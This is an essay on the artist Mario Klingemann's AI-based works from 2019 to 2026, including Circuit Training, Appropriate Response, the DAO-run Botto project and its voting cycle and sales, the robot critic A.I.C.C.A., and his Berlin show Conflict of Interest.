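In *Circuit Training* (2019), Klingemann let the public take part in the process. The Barbican Centre in London showed the work from 16 May to 26 August 2019 in *AI: More than Human*. The exhibition drew over 88,000 visitors, according to Universal Everything, a studio that also had a piece in it. Google Arts & Culture's *Installation photo of Mario Klingemann's 'Circuit Training'* (2019) describes the work as a three-part installation.

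Visitors entered a photo booth, where a camera recorded their facial expressions, their clothes and the colours they were wearing. The system trained its networks on this material and used them to make portraits and abstract images. It learned which images people found interesting from visitors' judgements and from how much attention they paid to each one, then composed the final part of the work from the most appealing images. Visitors therefore supplied both the training pictures and the judgements, which Klingemann had supplied himself for *Memories of Passersby I*.

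Klingemann was also interested in how people use the time that machines are meant to save them. In Blackdove's *Circuit Training*, he says that nobody can store this time, so people spend it with other machines that are supposed to make it interesting. Visitors to the installation step into a booth, and the work is designed to take up as much of their time as possible. A social media feed does something similar when it learns from what its users look at.

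The design magazine *Eye* (2019) found the visual results of *Circuit Training* "uninspiring" and its aspiration problematic, but thought the piece hinted at a deeper change in how images are made. The complaint about the results is plausible, because combining many people's tastes could produce something bland, as happened when Klingemann trained a network on many people's faces for *Alternative Face*. His own swiping followed only one person's taste. He still kept the idea of letting a crowd judge, and Raster describes Botto, which he started in 2021, as a successor to *Circuit Training*.

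### Appropriate Response

Klingemann's next installation, *Appropriate Response*, produced sentences instead of pictures. It opened in Madrid in February 2020 in the exhibition *Still Human*. It consists of a wooden church-style kneeler in front of a split-flap display, a board with turning letters like those once used in stations and airports. According to Colección SOLO's *Still Human* (2020), the display has 125 letters and a computer runs a custom-trained GPT-2.

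GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a neural network that learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making one prediction after another. Klingemann trained it on 60,000 well-known quotations so that it would write something like aphorisms.

While nobody is kneeling, the board shows random letters that keep changing. With 26 letters and a space, 125 positions allow about 10^179 different texts, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The 1985 bitmaps had the same problem with pixels instead of letters. Klingemann made the comparison himself in a 2020 Goethe-Institut interview whose title quotes him, *Words behave like pixels and sentences like pictures*. When somebody kneels, the language model generates one of the rare readable texts. Maas gives an example that sounds like sensible advice until the last word: "The best thing I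 can do is get out of bed every year."

According to Ars Electronica's description of *Appropriate Response*, no two visitors will ever receive the same line. Visitors only kneel, so the model has no information with which to tailor the sentence to them. Klingemann told Maas that they usually take it as a personal message anyway. "They give the sentence meaning," he said, and that was what he cared about. He meant the piece as a reply to the attention economy, in which people read a great deal into short posts on Twitter. The kneeler encourages visitors to find meaning in the sentence, because anyone who has just knelt in public probably wants it to mean something.

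The work received an honorary mention in the Interactive Art + category of the 2020 Prix Ars Electronica, a competition for art made with technology. Klingemann gave a talk about it for the *Prix Forum Interactive Art +*.

### Machines that do not die

In the same year Klingemann became more doubtful about machines as artists. The headline of a June 2020 interview in the Spanish newspaper El País quotes him as saying that machines will not be able to create art until they have a motivation, and that "they don't die." He told Maas that people's greatest motivation is their mortality, while the only one a machine might have is to find a way to power itself without people, which he did not expect any time soon.

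In February 2019 he had told Verbist he was confident that "machine artists" would make more interesting work than humans in the near future. The two views are compatible if interesting work is not necessarily art, since a system could surprise people with every picture and still have no reason to make one. But then better networks would not be enough to achieve his goal of making himself redundant, so that goal was further away than it had seemed in 2017.

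It is less clear why the reason has to be death. Mortality limits people's time and makes them decide how to use it, which is a fair explanation of why they care. But Klingemann usually described his own motives differently. He told Maas that he was "addicted to surprise", and Verbist that he tried to avoid boredom and satisfy his curiosity. If those motives are enough to make a person an artist, a machine might need curiosity rather than a limited lifespan.

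### The exhibition record to 2020

Klingemann's own list, *Exhibitions*, runs from a Turin biennale in 2002 to 2020. It has 24 entries for the years up to 2015 and 22 for 2019 alone. That year he showed *Memories of Passersby I* at the State Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg, the Kunstverein in Hannover and a cultural centre in Riyadh. *Uncanny Mirror* went to Basel and St Petersburg, and *Circuit Training* went from London to Groningen, then to Liverpool in 2020. Some entries on the list are performances or contributions to other artists' works, not solo shows.

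Short biographies tend to pick out the most famous museums. In early 2019 Sotheby's, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Art of Mario Klingemann*, wrote that museums showing his works had included the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and the Centre Pompidou in Paris. Kate Vass Galerie, a gallery in Zurich, names the same three. His list supports them to different degrees:

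- **MoMA:** the only entry is a workshop, "Archives as Instigator", in April 2014. A workshop is not an exhibition of his art.
- **The Metropolitan Museum:** the entry is *X Degrees of Separation*, as part of *We Wear Culture* in June 2017.
- **The Centre Pompidou:** the only entry is *Neural Decay*, in the exhibition *Neurones* from 26 February to 20 April 2020. This is a real museum showing, but it opened just over a year after Sotheby's had already mentioned the Pompidou.

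Klingemann may have left an earlier appearance at the Pompidou out of the list. Sotheby's also names the Photographers' Gallery in London, where he showed his neurography from January to March 2018.

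## Botto and the practice since 2021

In February 2021 Klingemann was among the first artists to put work on Hic et Nunc, according to Fakewhale's *RIP HEN*. Hic et Nunc was a marketplace for NFTs, unique records on a blockchain (a public ledger kept by many computers) that people use to sell digital works and trace their ownership. Artnome credited him with leading the way in bringing other artists to the site. When the site's founder, Rafael Lima, shut it down that November, Klingemann called it an "irresponsible act of rage", according to *Founder of Hic et Nunc pulls the plug on the leading digital art marketplace* (Shaw, 2021). The NFTs survived on the blockchain, and other sites soon listed them. By then Klingemann had launched Botto, which was also meant to carry on without its founder.

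### Who made Botto

Klingemann announced Botto in October 2021. Articles call him its creator, initiator, co-founder or father. The idea was his, but he built it with several other people and companies.

Botto's website traces the idea to 2006, when he was exploring generative programs that could judge their own output. Weiss (2023), in *This artist has generated $3 million in less than 2 years*, reports that he later thought of having several AI artists compete for human approval. In 2018 he wrote an unpublished white paper on a single artist managed by a crowd. Botto's *Acknowledgements* and the credits in S+T+ARTS Prize's *Botto* divide the rest of the work roughly like this:

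| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Mario Klingemann | Designed the art engine, which makes the images and pre-selects them |
| ElevenYellow, a software collective | Planned the first version with Carbono and supplied developers |
| Carbono, a crypto studio | Helped plan the first version and advised on the token |
| Colección SOLO | Joined as a founding partner and supplied art advice, project management and exhibition staff |
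| Simon Hudson | Co-leads the project and runs its organisation |
| Thomas Mead | Co-led the project as head of product |

Hudson had worked in science communication at Element AI, an AI company in Montreal. He saw Klingemann's announcement one night, joined the project's chat server and offered to help with the documentation. He told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that he did not found Botto but joined on the first day and was the first person hired from the DAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions and holds money through votes and contracts recorded on a blockchain. BottoDAO's members hold a token called $BOTTO and vote on the images, budgets, exhibitions and changes to the system.

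Klingemann's title is guardian. According to Botto's documentation, he is the only person who works on the AI part of the code. He adjusts how the votes train the system, adds capabilities that the members have approved, and enforces a rule against direct interference, so nobody may write a prompt for Botto or retouch a picture. Since a vote in July 2024 he can also add new image models without asking the members each time, provided the models are open-source and not specialised in one style. He can add them only at the start of a new 13-week period. He can't choose a picture, but he has a good deal of influence over what kinds of picture Botto can make. In his view the art lies in the model, which would make this influence a large part of the artist's job.

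### The weekly cycle

One round of the original process takes a week:

1. A text generator combines random words and phrases into prompts and adds the theme of the current period, if there is one.
2. Several text-to-image models turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 images.
3. A taste model, which has learned from past votes to predict how people will vote, picks 350 of them.
4. These join a pool of 1,050 images. Voters see two at a time and choose the one they prefer.
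5. On Tuesday the image with the most voting points wins. The project mints it, which means recording it as an NFT, and auctions it from Wednesday to Friday on the marketplace SuperRare.
6. The winner and the 349 images with the lowest scores leave the pool, which makes room for the next 350.

The votes then affect two parts of the system. The text generator becomes more likely to reuse features of prompts that led to popular images, and the taste model updates its predictions. The system also includes some images unlike any it has shown before, to keep this feedback loop from narrowing too quickly.

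The taste model filters out 199 of every 200 images before anyone looks at them. Klingemann used to swipe through his own pictures at roughly 2,000 an hour. At that pace, a person would need 35 hours to sort the same 70,000 images.

Anyone can log in and vote with 100 free points. Members who lock up $BOTTO tokens get more points, which they can use to improve a favourite's chances of going to auction. But Botto's *FAQ* says that extra points have no effect on how the system is trained to make new pictures, where every vote counts the same. In the last week of each period nobody votes, and the system selects the work itself.

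Voters who hold tokens share 40 per cent of the proceeds, down from half in 2023. Most of the rest goes to a treasury that pays for servers and development.

Sources give very different figures for the number of images Botto makes each week, mostly because the system has grown. *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* (2022) put it at about 300 a day that October, or 2,100 a week. *Botto*, a machine-learning workshop paper by Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022), gave 4,000 a week. By then the system used Stable Diffusion as well as its two original networks: VQGAN, which makes an image, and CLIP, which scores how well the image fits the text. Botto (2023) gave about 8,000 that December, and the documentation as updated in 2025 gives up to 70,000.

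Jebb (2025), in *Semi-autonomous artists can offer society new means of working with AI*, wrote that Botto had made 20,000 images a week since 2021. That is probably an average, because by January 2025 it had made more than four million images that nobody had voted on, or about 24,000 a week. In March 2026, CNN's Chung and Holland gave a figure of 70,000 a day in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human*. At that rate Botto would make over 25 million images a year, but they also reported a total of only about seven million unseen images. Hudson gives 70,000 a week, which fits that total.

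### Botto's own code

In 2024 Klingemann and the DAO tested whether Botto could write programs that draw, rather than writing prompts. The programs use p5.js, a free code library for making graphics in a web browser, so the results can move or respond to the viewer. For 19 weeks Botto used language models to write short sketches, then made new ones by changing an existing sketch or combining two. Klingemann had used the same kind of evolutionary search for *MonaTweeta II*, but this one had no picture to copy, so people had to judge which sketches were better.

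In a second phase, which ended in February 2025, participants could also explain their votes. Klingemann told Fakhr, in *The Giraffe in the Machine*, that likes and dislikes had turned out to be too simple for judging code. Participants commented on what a sketch lacked and how to improve it, and the system used these comments to write the next version. They enjoyed it so much that there were soon over 6,000 sketches. The system then ran a kind of tournament, halving the field each round based on votes and comments, until 22 remained.

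The gallery Verse showed these in London that month as *Algorithmic Evolution* and auctioned them. Together with a separate edition, they brought in about $850,000. Most were grid-like abstractions, but the top-voted work was a childlike animation of an elephant chasing a giraffe, which sold for $127,575. Klingemann, who calls the giraffe the patron saint of AI, was alarmed as the work climbed the rankings. He came to love it, partly because people have used giraffes to test AI models for years.

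Hudson asked him why a second AI model couldn't supply the comments. Klingemann answered that it would have the same flaw as the first. He said the language models of early 2025 could get 90 or even 95 per cent of the way, but could not detect when their own choices had left them stuck, and a person had to nudge them.

Since July 2025 another process has run beside the original one, using what the project calls a knowledge graph, a structured record of Botto's own history and of the art world. The record stays the same when the project changes language models. The DAO also voted in 2025 to let the system choose its own themes. Until then the system had proposed ten themes and the members had picked one. The first theme it chose alone, in early 2026, was "Collapse Aesthetics".

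### Sales and the Hong Kong installation

Botto's first work, *Asymmetrical Liberation*, is a tangle of abstract human figures. It sold in October 2021 for 79.4 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), then worth about $325,000. The second, *Scene Precede*, sold for about $430,000. These sales came near the height of the NFT boom, and prices soon fell. In April 2023, Weiss reported that the latest work had sold for just under $14,000. Even so, Klingemann liked to joke that Botto had earned more in under two years than he had in several decades.

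By September 2024 sales had passed $4 million. The next month Sotheby's in New York held a solo show and sold six works for $351,600. In Botto's *Sotheby's Press Release* (2024), Klingemann said the invitation made him immensely proud and "a tiny bit envious", since he had not managed this himself. Botto's review of 2025 reports revenue of about $1.84 million, including the code series and resale royalties. These figures add up to a little over $6 million, the total that La Sala (2026) and CNN reported in March 2026. The first two works account for about an eighth of that total.

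That month BottoDAO showed an installation at Art Basel Hong Kong. Two cameras watched the visitors. Every two or three minutes the system picked one, estimated the emotion on their face and turned the result into a virtual character. It then held an internal discussion with this character, and the artwork on a large screen changed to reflect the discussion. Each session lasted two hours and produced a video. Prices for the 20 videos started at $12,000 each.

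Visitors who became part of a video received a receipt for a share in it. A quarter of the proceeds was to go to participants in $BOTTO tokens, provided they had a cryptocurrency wallet. At the minimum price, that quarter is $3,000 a video. A two-hour session has room for 40 to 60 people, so an equal split would give each about $50 to $75.

Hudson had told Meier before the fair that the installation would also be an experiment. Different language models would take turns running the system while the image model and the memory stayed the same, so that people could see how much depends on the language model.

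### How autonomous is Botto?

The project's documentation calls Botto "a fully autonomous artist". Jebb calls it semi-autonomous because it still receives a lot of human input from the DAO, Hudson and Klingemann. People vote on the images, approve changes to the system, arrange the exhibitions and set up the screens. Klingemann and colleagues conceded in their 2022 paper that presenting a machine as an agent "can obscure the large human role in the system".

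Some members also have more influence than others. BottoDAO has more than 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active, but Hudson says only 100 to 200 usually vote each week. A single large token holder can therefore change which picture wins, and because rewards depend on the points a member spends, that holder also receives a large share of the money. Hudson openly calls the system plutocratic and would like large holders to lend their votes to art schools or museums. At a London panel chaired by Jebb in February 2025, Klingemann said that a member who tips the result may have better taste than the average, which is possible, though owning many tokens is poor evidence of it.

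Voting also affects what Botto's art looks like. *In Search of Aesthetic Consensus* (Estorick, 2026) studied the 52 works of the first year and found that the range of colours narrowed and human figures became rarer. Estorick also noticed a painterly slickness, which he attributes partly to the image model and partly to the crowd. Klingemann told the panel that Botto tries to please as many people as possible, which he called ironic, since artists are supposed to challenge them. He thought nobody would have accepted a more difficult Botto. He also said new members initially vote for what looks pretty, but start to think more like artists over time.

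Hudson answers doubts about Botto's autonomy by saying that all artists work with feedback. "Does that violate their agency?" he asked Weiss. "I don't think so." This is a good answer to the complaint that people vote, since painters also notice what sells and dealers decide what to hang. But a painter can ignore the dealer, while votes automatically change Botto's prompts and taste model. Members can also replace the image models, and no audience has comparable control over a painter.

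Klingemann's own description gives people a larger role. In a talk in Macau in December 2024, he called Botto an "inverse cyborg", a "machine augmented by humans" (Fortune, *An 'inverse cyborg' named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology*, 2025). A cyborg is a person with machine parts, so in an inverse cyborg the machine is at the centre and people do what it cannot. At the London panel he went further and said that everyone who takes part in Botto is Botto. If so, the voters do not threaten its autonomy, because they are part of it. But Botto is then an organisation with a machine in it, and its success is weaker evidence about his original question of whether a machine can be an artist.

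An audience member at the panel objected that Botto has no intention and nothing of its own to express. Klingemann replied that an intention would be a story the machine tells itself, and that people make art from such stories too. In 2020 he had taken a stricter view, saying that machines lacked a motivation. He now says that Botto sells pictures to make the money "that keeps it alive". The art engine does not learn directly from this apparent motivation, because the sale price plays no part in training, according to Botto's documentation. The need for money can still influence the voters, who earn a share.

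Botto achieved one part of Klingemann's 2017 aim of making himself redundant, in that his taste no longer decides what gets shown. He told Fakhr that Botto sometimes makes art he would not put on his own wall. He also can't sell it, because he doesn't own it.

### A.I.C.C.A.

Klingemann's next machine was A.I.C.C.A. (Artificially Intelligent Critical Canine), a furry, life-size robot dog that critiques art. He presented it to the press in Madrid on 5 June 2023, according to ArtAsiaPacific's *Fuzzy Criticism*. It moves around an exhibition, finds an artwork with its camera and uses a language model to write a short critique, which comes out of its rear end on receipt paper.

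Klingemann told Chen, in *Meet A.I.C.C.A.*, that the rear was a practical place for the printer. He was happy with the other meanings, however, and said people were being buried under "digital diarrhea". He argued that as machines make more pictures, people increasingly become tired spectators. The dog makes this worse by adding a page of text to every picture, which is part of the joke. He also told Euronews (2023) that he has no grudge against critics, because the worst thing that can happen to an artist is to be ignored.

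In the interview *Mario Klingemann & A.I.C.C.A. on Alien Perspective* (Bauman, 2025), Klingemann said that the dog's critiques come from a general language model with a detailed prompt, correcting Chen's claim that he had trained it on art and art writing. He trained only the vision system, marking by hand what was art and what was not in footage from fairs and photographs of exhibitions, work much like sorting the British Library's pictures into folders. He called the dog a direct response to Botto, since art also needs someone to interpret it. At the end of the interview he disclosed that he had written many of his answers with AI assistance, though he said the ideas were his.

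He admitted to Chen that some of the critiques were perceptive and others were like throwing darts blindfolded. Readers have to judge which are perceptive, as they do with the sentences in *Appropriate Response*.

### Conflict of Interest

On 27 April 2026 Klingemann opened *Conflict of Interest* at SLEEK Art Space in Berlin, with music videos from the past ten years and a new series called *Weapons of Mass Distraction*. The curator, Anika Meier, had asked him what connected his work with AI, and the title was one of his suggestions. In Meier's *Conflict of Interest by Mario Klingemann at SLEEK Art Space*, he describes the conflict as having to work "against myself and against everything that already exists". He also had a more practical conflict, since he was complaining about a flood of AI images while looking after a system that makes up to 70,000 a week.

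In *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, Klingemann suppresses or deletes the most obvious activations in an image model's network, which then has to continue with the weak ones. An activation is the strength of a unit's response to a pattern it has learned. Normally, a strong activation has a large effect on what the network does next, so something that faintly resembles a ship can end up as a ship.

This reverses DeepDream, which strengthened faint responses. It is closer to *Neural Glitch*, though he now targets whatever stands out rather than altering weights at random. The network compensates, as he had seen with the glitches. He told Meier that it "keeps repairing itself" and tries to make meaning from what little remains. If he removes the ship, something else may start to turn into one.

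He wants the results to be what he calls inert images, which do not have to perform and which nobody has optimised for attention. Anyone can now type a few words and get a picture that might go viral, so "good" and "interesting" no longer help him choose between outputs. He ruled out disturbing images because nobody would want to look at them. Boring images did not solve the problem either, and he and Meier soon dropped the title *Embrace the Boredom*. Meier compared looking at the series to looking out to sea and searching for a ship or a gull to fix her eyes on.

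This is a big change for someone who had called himself addicted to surprise. It is also nearly the opposite of Botto, whose taste model is used to find pictures that people will vote for. But he was still interested in patterns. The exhibition included a wall of what he calls boring landscapes, and SLEEK's *Champagne Breakfast & Artist Talk* describes how a structure appears when visitors see them all together. He has collected thousands of found images and looks through them for such patterns, which he calls a Sisyphean task because the brain gets bored as soon as it has recognised one.

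Klingemann, who as a teenager wanted to hand over seeing to the machine, now asks what only people can see. For the same reason, he sometimes keeps new works offline so that they do not become training data. A model trained on them could soon make more like them, and they would no longer be a retreat from what machines produce. He had kept his own models and training pictures private in 2018 for a similar reason.

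Other artists may find this hard to accept from him. He trained *The Butcher's Son* on photographs he had collected from Tumblr, and Botto relies on image models that others trained on enormous collections. In February 2025 a group of artists published an open letter against a Christie's sale of AI art that included a work by Botto. They objected that some of the pieces came from models trained on artists' work without permission. Klingemann's stated reason for staying offline is to protect a place to work rather than a right to be paid. SLEEK's website still shows at least two pictures from *Weapons of Mass Distraction*.
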